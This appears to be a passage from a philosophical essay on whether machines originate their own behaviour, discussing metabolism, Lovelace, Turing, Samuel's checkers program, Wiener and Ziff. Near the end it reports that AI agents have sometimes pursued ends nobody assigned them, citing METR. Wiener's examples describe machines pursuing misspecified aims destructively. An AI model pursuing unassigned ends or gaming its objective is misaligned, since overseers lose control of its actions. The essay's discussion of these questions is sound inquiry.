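| Robot vacuum cleaner | A charging dock that it drives to when its battery is low | A pet cat that walks to its bowl |
| EcoBot-II | Bacteria on board that digest dead flies | A cow in a barn, whose gut microbes help it digest hay |

An unborn baby gets all her energy from her mother, but when the baby kicks, her mother isn't kicking. So a movement can be one's own even when somebody else continuously supplies the energy for it. If you unplug a laptop in the middle of a chess game, it can run on its battery for a few hours, but that doesn't make its next move any more its own than the last one.

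Around 1950, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) describes how they moved around the floor on electric power and occasionally abandoned what they were doing to recharge their batteries. The state of the battery affected what the robot did next, somewhat as hunger does in a duck. This is a better candidate for internal initiative than a clock that sends a model the word "continue", because recharging serves a need of the machine. But the link between battery and behaviour is very simple, and people provided the charger, just as they fill a cat's bowl.

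EcoBot-II, which researchers in Bristol built in the 2000s, ran on food. It carried eight microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria from sewage sludge broke down dead flies and released electrons. The robot stored the charge until it had enough to creep briefly towards a light and send a temperature reading by radio. With one fly in each cell, it could run for days. People had to load the flies, but a later version, EcoBot-III, collected its own food and got rid of the waste.

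Getting energy the way animals do doesn't make a machine the source of its behaviour. EcoBot-II gets its energy from flies, but it mostly waits for enough charge to move a little closer to a lamp. A parcel-picking robot that runs on mains electricity can follow a parcel that slips. Running that robot on flies instead wouldn't give it a better claim to its own movements.

### Building and repairing a body

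A more serious argument concerns how the energy is used. A duck uses its food to swim, but also to grow feathers, replace worn-out cells and heal cuts. A robot uses electricity to move and compute, but people make its parts and replace them when they break.

Immanuel Kant contrasted machines with organisms in section 65 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel in a watch can move another but can't produce it. Each part is there for the sake of the others, but it exists because a watchmaker outside the watch had an idea of the whole and built the parts to fit. A watch therefore can't replace a missing wheel, repair itself or make other watches. But in a tree, the branches grow the leaves and the leaves feed the branches. Kant concluded that a machine has only the power to move, whereas an organism also has the power to form itself.

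People often use this contrast against machines, but Kant grants that a watch has motive power. It lacks the ability to make and mend itself. He also thought that we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes in order to understand them, but he did not claim we can know that they do.

Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher, was less cautious. He started from metabolism, the chemical activity through which an organism constantly takes in new matter and discards old. Jonas thought this gave organisms a "needful freedom", as *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas* (Marcos, 2023) explains. A duck doesn't depend on any particular atoms, since it can replace them and still be the same duck. But unlike a stone, which stays a stone without doing anything, the duck has to keep replacing its atoms or die.

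Other writers compare an organism to a stream, which lasts only as long as water flows through it. *Reconceptualizing the Organism* (2018) uses thermodynamics to argue that this is a better comparison than a complex machine. The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist points out that a switched-off machine can stay as it is indefinitely. A duck, by contrast, dies if its metabolism stops. The contrast isn't perfect, though. Boden notes that frozen spores may stop metabolising altogether, and we don't call them dead if they can start again.

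Jonas drew two distinct conclusions from metabolism. One is that an organism has a goal of its own, to go on existing, because it will cease to exist unless it does certain things. The other is that every organism has some kind of inner life, however faint, because it must be sensitive to its surroundings to select what it needs from them. *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* objects that Jonas's view of organisms is anthropomorphic. The objection is convincing against the claim about inner life, since a coin-sorting machine also selects without, presumably, feeling anything. But food could still be good for a bacterium, in the sense of keeping it alive, even if the bacterium feels nothing.

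### Three meanings of metabolism

Boden asked whether anything without a metabolism could be alive, and found that the answer depends on which of three things people mean by "metabolism".

| Meaning | What it requires | Machines that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy dependence | The system needs energy to exist | Any running program |
| An energy supply of its own | The system receives or collects a limited amount of energy and spends it on its behaviour | Grey Walter's tortoises |
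| Self-building | The system uses and budgets energy to build and maintain its own body | None that Boden knew of |

Some researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to create or simulate living things, thought that creatures made entirely of software could be alive. Thomas Ray, for example, filled a virtual world with strings of code that copied themselves, competed for computer memory and evolved. Such creatures depend on energy, because their world disappears if somebody unplugs the computers, but a spreadsheet depends on energy in the same way.

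*Creatures*, a 1990s computer game, went further by simulating metabolism. Its animals, called norns, had virtual glucose, hormones and immune systems, and some players mourned when they died. Boden replied that norns had no actual glucose and therefore no actual metabolism. She argued that biologists use the word only for self-building, which involves many interlocking chemical processes that make the body's own molecules, store energy and deal with waste.

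By this standard, even EcoBot-II isn't alive. The metabolism inside it maintains the bacteria but doesn't repair the robot's wheels.

Boden's argument is persuasive about life, but it doesn't show that a machine can't be the source of its behaviour, and she didn't claim it did. She even says that robots that respond directly to their surroundings are "in a significant sense autonomous", especially if simulated evolution produced their design.

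### What is self-maintenance needed for?

Barandiaran and colleagues connect agency to self-maintenance. They think an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by a norm of its own.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
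| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium passes because its parts keep one another going, which separates it from its surroundings and makes some conditions good for it and others bad. It acts to get the good ones. A parcel-picking robot would presumably fail, because its designers decided what belongs to it and what counts as success. Barandiaran and colleagues say we shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside.

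However, they think life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, because other processes could sustain one another in a similar way. Their examples include habits and patterns of brain activity. A robot might qualify as an agent if its habits depended on each other to persist and it acted to preserve them, even if people still charged its battery and replaced its wheels.

Originating a movement probably doesn't require self-maintenance. Suppose a drug stopped all growth and repair in a duck's body for an hour but left its brain and muscles working. If the duck paddled to the bank during that hour, it would still be the one paddling. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so the sting does nothing to maintain the bee. But Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition of agency requires an agent's adjustments to help maintain some of the processes that constitute it, so the bee doesn't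 seem to count as the agent of its own sting. They could say that the colony is the agent, but then it is hard to say what the bee did.

Self-maintenance has more to do with whether anything is at stake for the system. If a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't reach its dock, it stops until somebody carries it back, and it is unharmed. A duck that goes too long without food dies, and nobody can revive it. Something is at stake for the duck because it has to keep itself alive and may fail.

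Self-maintenance isn't enough to give something a stake in what happens to it. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, yet blowing it out doesn't seem bad for the flame. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that the flame doesn't adjust how it interacts with its surroundings to stay alight, as a bacterium does to stay alive. That difference is real, but some people will think a bacterium has no more at stake than the flame because neither feels anything.

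Engineers could also make a robot's existence more precarious, for instance by making it lose everything it had learned if its battery ran out. The robot would then have something to lose, in a sense, but this looks too easy a way to give a machine a stake in what happens. Jonas would say the engineers had merely attached a penalty to a machine that doesn't produce itself. Someone who thinks having a stake depends on feeling would say the change made no difference.

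*A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of biological agency, defines agency as a system's ability to adjust its interactions with its surroundings from within and in anticipation. It separates agency from both self-production and goals, and describes cases in which features that usually occur together in organisms occur separately. This seems better than using one property to account for all of them. A robot could anticipate where a parcel will slide and adjust its movements, yet have no body that it maintains and nothing to lose if it drops the parcel.

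One could still insist that nothing really acts unless it has a stake in the outcome. This would rule out today's robots, however they are powered, because they have no stake in whether their aims are met. It would also rule out a robot that ran on sunlight and never needed charging.

### Where does the system end?

Whether power comes from "outside" depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A robot vacuum cleaner gets its electricity from outside, but if the house has solar panels and we treat the whole house as the system, the house powers its own cleaning. A duck's leg muscles, considered alone, also get their energy from outside, through the blood.

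In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the same is true of agency in general. They divide the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed into four, and argue that applying each one requires first making a choice that they regard as arbitrary. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

- **The boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a learning program, we could include the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best strategy for the "agent" may change as a result.
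- **The source of action.** A wrecking ball knocks over a wall, but a bird flaps its own wings. To identify the source in less obvious cases, we can draw up a model of what causes what. Whether an agent appears in the model can depend on which variables we include.
- **The goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C can count as having the goal of setting it to 20°C. Since any behaviour fits some goal, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.
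- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It isn't adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

If Abel and colleagues are right, we can't say whether a computer or a duck is the source of its actions until we specify a frame. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof for later.

An earlier argument by Barandiaran and colleagues can serve as an objection. If a robot is a distinct thing only because an engineer treats it as one, the engineer must be a distinct thing too. If that also depends on an observer, then someone else must treat that observer as distinct, and so on forever. They conclude that some things must draw their own boundaries. A cell does this by producing the membrane that holds it together. They also offer a test that doesn't involve an observer. A process belongs to a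 system if it depends on other processes in the system and helps to keep others going. Sunlight keeps a plant going but doesn't depend on the plant, so it is outside the system.

Abel and colleagues could reply that nobody has to choose a frame. A train's speed is relative to a frame of reference, and would be even if there were no physicists. In the same way, a duck could be an agent relative to some frames and not others without an observer deciding anything, which would stop the regress.

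However, it wouldn't show that the choice of frame is arbitrary, because some frames explain far more than others. People can reasonably disagree about whether Bohr's stick belongs to the person, but nobody would draw the boundary around only the stick and the person's left leg. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive and explanatory power as one possibility. By that standard, a boundary around the duck works well, because what the duck notices and wants explains where it goes.

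*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) examines how actions start within a system's boundary and leaves aside how the system fixes that boundary. With language models, the two questions are hard to separate. The same weights may serve thousands of conversations at once, and they do nothing until hardware runs them. An agent also includes software tools and perhaps a notebook. If we drew the boundary to include the user, even the prompt would come from inside the system.

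For the agent that investigated the slow website, a sensible boundary would include the running model, its tools and the record of what it had found so far. We would need to know about these to predict that it would give up on the database after the test. Including the power station would not improve that prediction.

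## Can a machine do only what was put into it?

A power company supplies a computer's energy but doesn't decide what the computer does. The programmer seems more likely to decide that, and many people think a machine can only give back what its programmers put into it, perhaps rearranged. They often quote Ada Lovelace in support, although her claim was narrower.

### What Lovelace claimed

In 1843 Lovelace published her translation of a French article about Babbage's Analytical Engine by the military engineer L. F. Menabrea, with long notes of her own. In the last of these *Notes by the Translator*, she warns that people tend to overrate anything new, and then to undervalue it once they find that they expected too much. To prevent this, she states that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow a mathematical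 analysis, but it can't anticipate mathematical truths. People often date these remarks to 1842, when the French original appeared.

Readers have taken this to mean that a machine can't produce new results, can't surprise anyone, or can't start anything on its own.

Lovelace plainly thought that the Engine could produce new results. She stresses that it could solve formulas that nobody had ever worked out. She mentions a comparison of astronomers' calculations of about 295 coefficients for irregularities in the moon's motion. Only 101 agreed exactly, and 14 differed even in sign. She thought that such discrepancies usually came from slips in calculation, which the Engine would eliminate. People could also make up formulas at random and get results that they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", although she doubted that this would be more than a philosophical amusement. She thought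 the Engine might even compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between notes in a suitable form.

Her main worked example is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many parts of mathematics. Her formula gives each number in terms of the earlier ones. In her numbering, which uses only odd subscripts, the first three are:

B₁ = 1/6

B₃ = 3/10 − 2B₁ = −1/30

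B₅ = 5/14 − 3B₁ − 5B₃ = 1/42

The Engine would use each result to compute the next, and could continue forever. Whoever prepared its punched cards would need to know the formula, but not the fiftieth result.

Lovelace denied that the Engine could find the formula. She writes elsewhere in the notes that it is enough for us to know the series of operations to go through, but we do have to know that series. Her remark is therefore mostly about method and has little to do with surprise. She also assumes that the Engine has no initiative, since it waits for orders.

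### Turing on surprise

The best-known reply is Turing's, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first defends Lovelace, saying that she was describing the machine she knew and had no evidence that any machine could learn. But he thought the Analytical Engine might have been able to do more than she realised. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including any that could learn.

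He then considers the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, and asks who can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from what a teacher taught them or from following well-known principles. This is a fair challenge to anyone who holds machines to a stricter standard than people. But it doesn't show that machines originate anything, because one could also conclude that people don't either.

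Turing thought it better to ask whether a machine can surprise us, and he answered that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was mostly because he calculated hastily and forgot what he had assumed. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine.

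The book is a poor example, because when a novel surprises us we credit the novelist. Surprise also depends heavily on the observer. A man who forgets he set an alarm clock will be surprised when it rings, even though the clock hasn't originated anything.

Unpredictability is also easy to produce. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a small program he ran on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. The program followed a fixed rule and learned nothing, yet he defied anyone to study its replies and predict the next one.

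Turing's stronger point is that people think machines can't surprise us because they assume that anybody who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, a machine that works out consequences would add nothing. He says that philosophers and mathematicians are particularly prone to this mistake. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, but nobody becomes a good player by reading them.

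### A machine that goes to school

Turing's other reply addresses what Lovelace actually said about method. He wanted a computer that could pass for a human being in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate could perhaps write the program in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program that resembled a child's mind, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. If the first child program learned badly, the experimenter would try another.

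Part of the education would use rewards and punishments. The builder would design the machine to be less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. This is an early description of what people now call reinforcement learning. Turing notes that the method doesn't assume that the machine feels anything. He had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but his teaching methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

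Turing also saw why rewards and punishments wouldn't be enough. Each signal gives the pupil about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question, so twenty signals can pick out at most one possibility in 2²⁰, or about a million, which is far too few to convey a poem. A child who had to learn "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit a great many times. The teacher would therefore also need to give the machine instructions in some language.

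A machine can change some of its own rules while its program stays fixed. This can seem paradoxical, because the program already states how the machine will respond to anything that might happen to it. Turing answers that the rules that change are temporary and more limited, and he suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress passes and repeals laws while the procedure for making them stays the same. In the tripling machine, the update rule stayed fixed while the weight went from 1 to nearly 3.

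Turing says a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it, while still being able to predict some of its behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of what the machine is doing at each moment. Turing thought learning machines made it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He correctly adds in a footnote that Lovelace didn't use the word "only", though her next sentence does set limits by denying that the Engine can anticipate truths.

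This is a better reply than the one about surprise. Lovelace assumed that somebody has to know the method before a machine can carry it out. If a machine can learn, its teacher needs to know what counts as doing the task well, but may have no idea how to do it.

### How Samuel's program learned checkers

Arthur Samuel's checkers program did this in practice. It could not examine every possible game, so it looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. It then chose the move that led to the best score, on the assumption that its opponent would also play as well as possible. The score had this form:

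score = piece advantage + w₁ × (term 1) + w₂ × (term 2) + … + w₁₆ × (term 16)

Samuel explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that he gave his program 38 terms that he thought might matter, of which it used 16 at a time. Each term compared the two sides in some respect, such as how freely their pieces could move. He didn't tell the program the right weights, because he didn't know them. He didn't even specify whether each term should count for or against a player.

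The program found the weights by checking its judgement at one point in a game against its judgement slightly later. Suppose it scored a position at 3, and after the next pair of moves it looked ahead and arrived at a score of 9. The first score was probably too low, so the terms that had counted in favour of the position deserved more weight, and those that had counted against it deserved less. For each term, the program kept a number, C, that recorded how well the term's sign had matched the sign of this difference. Its update rule was:

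change in C = (s − C) / N

Here s is 1 if the signs matched and −1 if they didn't. N starts at 16 and rises in steps to 256 as the term is used more, so early experience changes C quickly and later experience changes it slowly. Like the rules for the tripling machine and Pavlov's dog, this rule moves a number part of the way towards a target.

The program gave the largest weight to the term with the highest C. The other weights were smaller by powers of two, so a term whose C was a third as high got an eighth of the weight. If C became negative, the program reversed the term's sign. It moved a term that kept coming last to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the front.

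During practice the program played both sides, called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha had failed several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck where small changes could no longer help.

Samuel reports how the first 28 games went.

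| Games | Alpha's record against Beta | Standard of play |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 wins, 4 losses | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 wins, 1 loss | Steadily improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 wins, 2 losses | Tricky but beatable, according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 wins, 5 losses | Better than average |

Alpha won least often in the last seven games, even though the play was best then, because Beta had been receiving Alpha's successful weights and had become a stronger opponent. The learning was still erratic, and after all 28 games the program couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel then made several changes that stabilised the learning. He concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

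A later version of Samuel's checkers program beat one of America's best players in a single game, but *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes the program as greatly improved yet still unable to outplay checkers masters.

Samuel put a good deal into the program. He chose the 38 terms, and he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He also set its aim by fixing the piece advantage so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. The program learned how to pursue this aim but had no way of learning a different one. If he had reversed the sign, Samuel says, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have improved at that with practice.

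### The dispute in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that programs like this one refuted the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected this belief entirely. He thought that it was wrong and that it led people to assume they could always keep control of a machine they had made.

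Wiener's main evidence was that learning machines could beat the people who had programmed them at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He conceded that such a machine might have only a fixed list of factors to consider, but said that people who had played against these machines agreed that they showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted the parts of their strategy.

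He believed that these machines had partly escaped from their makers' control. He granted that people might in principle understand anything a machine does, but machines work so much faster that people might not understand it until long after the machine had finished. In one of his examples, somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

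Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have, he argues, are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer specified. He says that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

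The two men agreed about what the program could do. Samuel had announced that a computer could learn to outplay its programmer. He didn't change his mind later. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and said that people who shared it were blaming computers for human failings. He preferred Wiener's view from the early 1950s, that the danger in machines comes from our own stupidity, not from any will of their own.

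Wiener's examples from 1960 are compatible with much of this. In one, a factory makes as many bottles as possible because its owner programmed it to. In another, a machine trained on war games wins on points by a policy that destroys the country it was supposed to defend, because people wrote the wrong rules for victory. In both cases people supply the aim, and the machine pursues it in a way they didn't expect and wouldn't have wanted. So Samuel could be right that the aims of these machines came from people, and Wiener could still be right that supplying the aim doesn't guarantee control.

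### Causes, consequences and foresight

Samuel claimed that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in. Whether he was right depends on what "put in" means. He could have meant that what people put in causes everything the machine produces, that somebody could deduce everything it produces from what people put in, or that somebody foresaw everything it produces.

If Samuel meant that what people put into a machine causes what it does, he was nearly right, but this doesn't distinguish machines from people. A girl's genes, upbringing and schooling also cause what she later writes. Samuel anticipated this objection, which is why he said that his opponents must believe either in magic or in mechanical human beings. But these aren't the only options. Someone who thinks that choices can be real even if earlier events determine them can agree that there is no magic in a checkers program,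 and still deny that having causes makes a result less original.

Many of the causes of a machine's behaviour also come from people other than the programmer, or from nobody in particular. Samuel's program learned partly from games against human opponents, whose moves he didn't choose. A language model learns from text by millions of people, very few of whom have heard of its developers.

If Samuel meant that a program's results can be deduced from what was put into it, he was right about any program that doesn't use random numbers. Somebody with the code, the starting weights and a record of every input could in principle work out the final weights with pencil and paper. But every theorem in Euclid's *Elements* also follows from his starting assumptions, and readers who already know the assumptions still learn something from the proofs. Saying that a result isn't new because it could be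 deduced repeats the mistake Turing described, which is to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows its consequences.

A result is new if nobody knew or expected it before the machine produced it, even if it had ordinary causes and followed strictly from the program.

| Output | Caused by what people put in? | Deducible from it? | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmed machine turns 5 into 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
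| The Analytical Engine computes the fiftieth Bernoulli number | Yes | Yes | The method was, but the number need not be |
| Samuel's program settles on its weights | Yes, along with its opponents' moves | Yes, with a record of every game | No |
| A computer prints the result of an electronic dice throw | Only in part | No | No |

The dice throw shows that a result can be unforeseen without being worth having. A machine that printed random weights for checkers would produce unexpected results, but almost all of them would be useless. Samuel's program, by contrast, arrived at good weights because its procedure kept those that helped it judge positions and discarded others.

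One could still defend the popular belief by arguing that machines only ever rediscover what some person already knows. Samuel didn't know the right weights, but a checkers master might have known roughly how much each feature of a position matters. This argument was hard to refute in 1960, when the programs played worse than the best people.

### Proofs that nobody had

An unsolved problem in mathematics is a good test of this, because nobody can have put a solution into the machine if nobody has one. In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture after about eight days of searching. The conjecture says that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins had posed it in the 1930s, and neither he nor the other mathematicians who tried, including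 the logician Alfred Tarski, had proved it.

EQP's result disproves the claim that a machine can only give back what some person already knows. It is less clear how much credit EQP deserves for the proof, because McCune had programmed the rules it used to derive new equations. A defender of Samuel could say that McCune put in the method, but McCune can't have foreseen the proof, since nobody knew whether one existed.

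Lovelace said that the Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. McCune knew how to order EQP to search for a proof, but he didn't know the steps of the proof, so he couldn't have ordered a machine to carry them out. Lovelace's remark is still true of EQP if the order was to search, but then it doesn't rule out a machine finding things that nobody knows. Trained language models now prove new theorems too, but her remark fits them less well because nobody wrote the method they use to look for a proof.

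These models no doubt build their proofs, at least in large part, from techniques they picked up from human mathematicians. But human mathematicians also get most of their techniques from other people, and a new proof often combines known methods in a way nobody had tried. Turing made this point in 1950 when he compared teaching to planting a seed, and it is more persuasive now that models have produced new proofs.

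Mistakes are also hard to fit into Samuel's account. He allowed that a malfunctioning machine might produce something nobody had put in. But Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which its output is false. A model can make an error of conclusion while its hardware works correctly. If it gets a sign wrong in a proof, nobody put the wrong sign in, except in the weak sense that people built and trained the model.

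### Novelty without initiative

EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture shows that a machine can produce something new, but not that machines have initiative, because McCune chose the conjecture and started the search.

Novelty and initiative are different, though they are easy to confuse because a person who has original ideas usually also decides what to work on. A graduate student can prove a new theorem after her supervisor gives her the problem. A duck that wakes up hungry and swims to the same patch of weed as yesterday has initiative but does nothing new. So a model's proof is no less original because somebody assigned the problem, but its originality doesn't show that the model would have started on the problem by itself.

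Turing came close to this distinction with two comparisons. He said that a machine that only responds to an idea and then stops is like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared ideas to neutrons entering a nuclear pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from a neutron dies away, but in a large enough pile, it keeps growing. Suppose that each idea leads on average to r further ideas. If r is 0.5, one idea from outside produces a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds 2. If r is 1.2, the twentieth round alone contains about 38 ideas. Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size and a few were above it, and he asked whether a machine could be above it too. He called this a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

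A model that turns one prompt into a new proof looks much more like the large pile than the piano string. But even in the large pile, the first neutron comes from outside. A machine could therefore develop an idea much further than the person who supplied it did, and still need to be given one to start.

A user could also ask the model to find an interesting open question and answer it. The model would then choose the question, but Samuel would presumably call that choice a subsidiary intention, since the model derived it from the user's request.

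This part of his reply holds up better than the rest, but it needs a correction. Samuel said that a machine derives its subsidiary intentions by following rules that the programmer specified. That was roughly true of his own program, because he wrote its procedure for looking ahead and scoring positions. But when a trained model sets out to prove a theorem and decides to prove a simpler result first, the rule behind that decision was produced by training and not written by a programmer. AI agents have also sometimes pursued ends that nobody assigned them, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026. Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are always its programmer's is therefore too strong, even for machines that wait for a person to start them.

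## If its makers shaped it, whose behaviour is it?

Arthur Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's. Someone could agree with him and still grant that machines prove new theorems. A man who sets a snare catches the rabbit, even if he is asleep when the wire tightens and didn't know which rabbit would come. Perhaps a machine's makers are the real source of what it does in the same way.

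Parents shape their children, often deliberately, but when a girl lies at school, the lie is still her own. So shaping behaviour isn't enough to make it belong to whoever shaped it. Anyone who thinks a machine's behaviour belongs to its makers has to explain how the makers' shaping differs from a parent's.

### Tired after lifting a feather

In 1959 the philosopher Paul Ziff argued that robots can't have feelings. One of his reasons was that people can program them to act in any way at all. What a robot does, he wrote, "will depend on the whim of the man who makes it". Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, who quotes this remark and sides with Ziff, gives the example of a robot that acts tired after lifting a feather. The argument is roughly this:

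1. A robot's maker can program it to behave in any way in any situation.
2. If somebody could make a thing behave in any way they liked, its behaviour doesn't express feelings of its own.
3. So a robot's behaviour doesn't express feelings of its own.

Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, points out that Ziff's case doesn't depend on any particular technology, so advances in robotics haven't necessarily settled it. Ziff's first premise is still roughly true of trained systems. For example, a developer could train a language model to complain of exhaustion after every short question and to be cheerful after every long one.

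The second premise is the weak one. An actor can also seem exhausted after lifting a feather if a director asks, but this doesn't show that a removal man who has just carried a piano upstairs is pretending. Ziff's example shows that tired behaviour can occur without tiredness. It is also a reason to distrust such behaviour when somebody chose it for how it would look, or when a model learned it from text that tired people wrote. In those cases the behaviour is weak evidence of feeling, but it isn't evidence that feeling is absent.

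Long has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the maker's whims. He says that even if a robot acted tired at all the right times, its behaviour wouldn't come from its own needs and interests, as the removal man's does. In a published comment on another philosopher's work, he adds that a machine may search Mars for rocks that interest geologists without having any interest in rocks itself. This may well be true of the rover. But the objection is about what the rover lacks, so it would apply equally to a rover that had come together by chance.

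In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) replies to two popular arguments that resemble Ziff's. One is that a robot only plays back behaviour, as a record plays music, so when we laugh at its joke we are enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam answers that this leaves out robots that learn. Suppose a robot starts out as helpless as a newborn, grows up among people and one day makes up a joke. The programmer invented a system that could come to produce jokes, but didn't invent this joke and may never have heard one like it.

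The other argument is that a robot has no real character, because somebody could reprogram it tomorrow to do the opposite of what it does today. Putnam imagines a brain operation that turns a criminal into a good citizen but leaves him able to learn, develop and perhaps go back to crime. The man would still have a character after the operation. Putnam says a robot with the same psychology as a human being could be reprogrammed only as far as a human could.

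More generally, he objects that these arguments rely on two facts about robots that happen not to be true of us: robots are artefacts, and a designer selected their behaviour in advance.

1. If being an artefact with preselected behaviour showed that a thing wasn't conscious, then a discovery that we were such artefacts would show that we weren't conscious.
2. Such a discovery wouldn't show that.
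3. So being an artefact with preselected behaviour doesn't show that a thing isn't conscious.

Putnam thought that no discovery could settle whether robots with our psychology would be conscious, and that we would have to decide whether to treat them as fellow speakers.

His second premise is hard to deny for feelings. A woman with toothache would still have it after learning that superintelligent beings had made her. Her actions are a harder case. If those beings had also chosen in advance every word of her apology to her brother, she might reasonably wonder whether the apology was hers or theirs.

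People often make a simpler reply to Ziff: human beings are programmed too, by heredity and upbringing. If outside shaping stopped behaviour from being one's own, no human behaviour would be anyone's own. Some of it clearly is, so outside shaping doesn't have this effect. The conclusion seems right, but the word "programmed" makes the comparison look closer than it is. Nobody wrote a rule for a girl to follow when she is tired, and her parents couldn't have made her collapse under a feather if they had tried. Her upbringing is more like training than programming, since her parents mostly gave her examples, praise and scoldings and hoped these would work.

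### Hubert and Henrietta

Perhaps what matters is that people manufactured the robot. In *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, Lycan (2009) tests a similar idea about experience by imagining Hubert, whom scientists have assembled from billions of synthetic cells as a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of an existing man. Lycan thinks there is little doubt that Hubert would have experiences, and that if he didn't, his origin probably wouldn't be the reason.

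Much the same seems true of Hubert's behaviour. If he takes up the cello, it would be odd to say that the laboratory, not Hubert, is playing it.

A virus is destroying the nervous system of Henrietta, an ordinary woman, so surgeons replace all her neurons with tiny electronic devices, a few at a time. Her intelligence, personality and way of describing her feelings stay the same throughout. Lycan challenges anyone who thinks machines can't have experiences to say which operation ended hers. Long, whose remark about Mars comes from his comment on this paper, concedes that Henrietta is a harder case. He thinks her human needs might survive if the surgeons replaced only her nervous system, but he denies that a wholly inorganic replica would express feelings.

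Suppose that Henrietta visited her sister every Sunday before the operations and still does. It would be absurd to say that her surgeons now make these visits, so a person's actions don't pass to the people who made her parts. But Henrietta's surgeons copied her existing character, and Hubert's makers copied another person's. Neither team decided what sort of person to make, and that decision is what people usually have in mind when they say that a machine's behaviour belongs to its designers.

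### Kant's turnspit

A turnspit is a kitchen device that rotates meat over a fire. Some ran on a spring or a weight, so a cook could wind one up and leave it to turn by itself. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant used the turnspit to attack the view that an action is free as long as its causes are inside the person. On that view, a man pushed into a river doesn't enter it freely, but a man who jumps in because he wants to swim does.

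Kant thought it was a wretched evasion to call an action free because its causes are inside the agent. He argued that whatever happens now follows from what happened earlier, whether the earlier causes were gears or thoughts, and nobody has any power over the past. If inner causes were enough for freedom, he wrote, our freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, which also moves by itself once somebody has wound it up.

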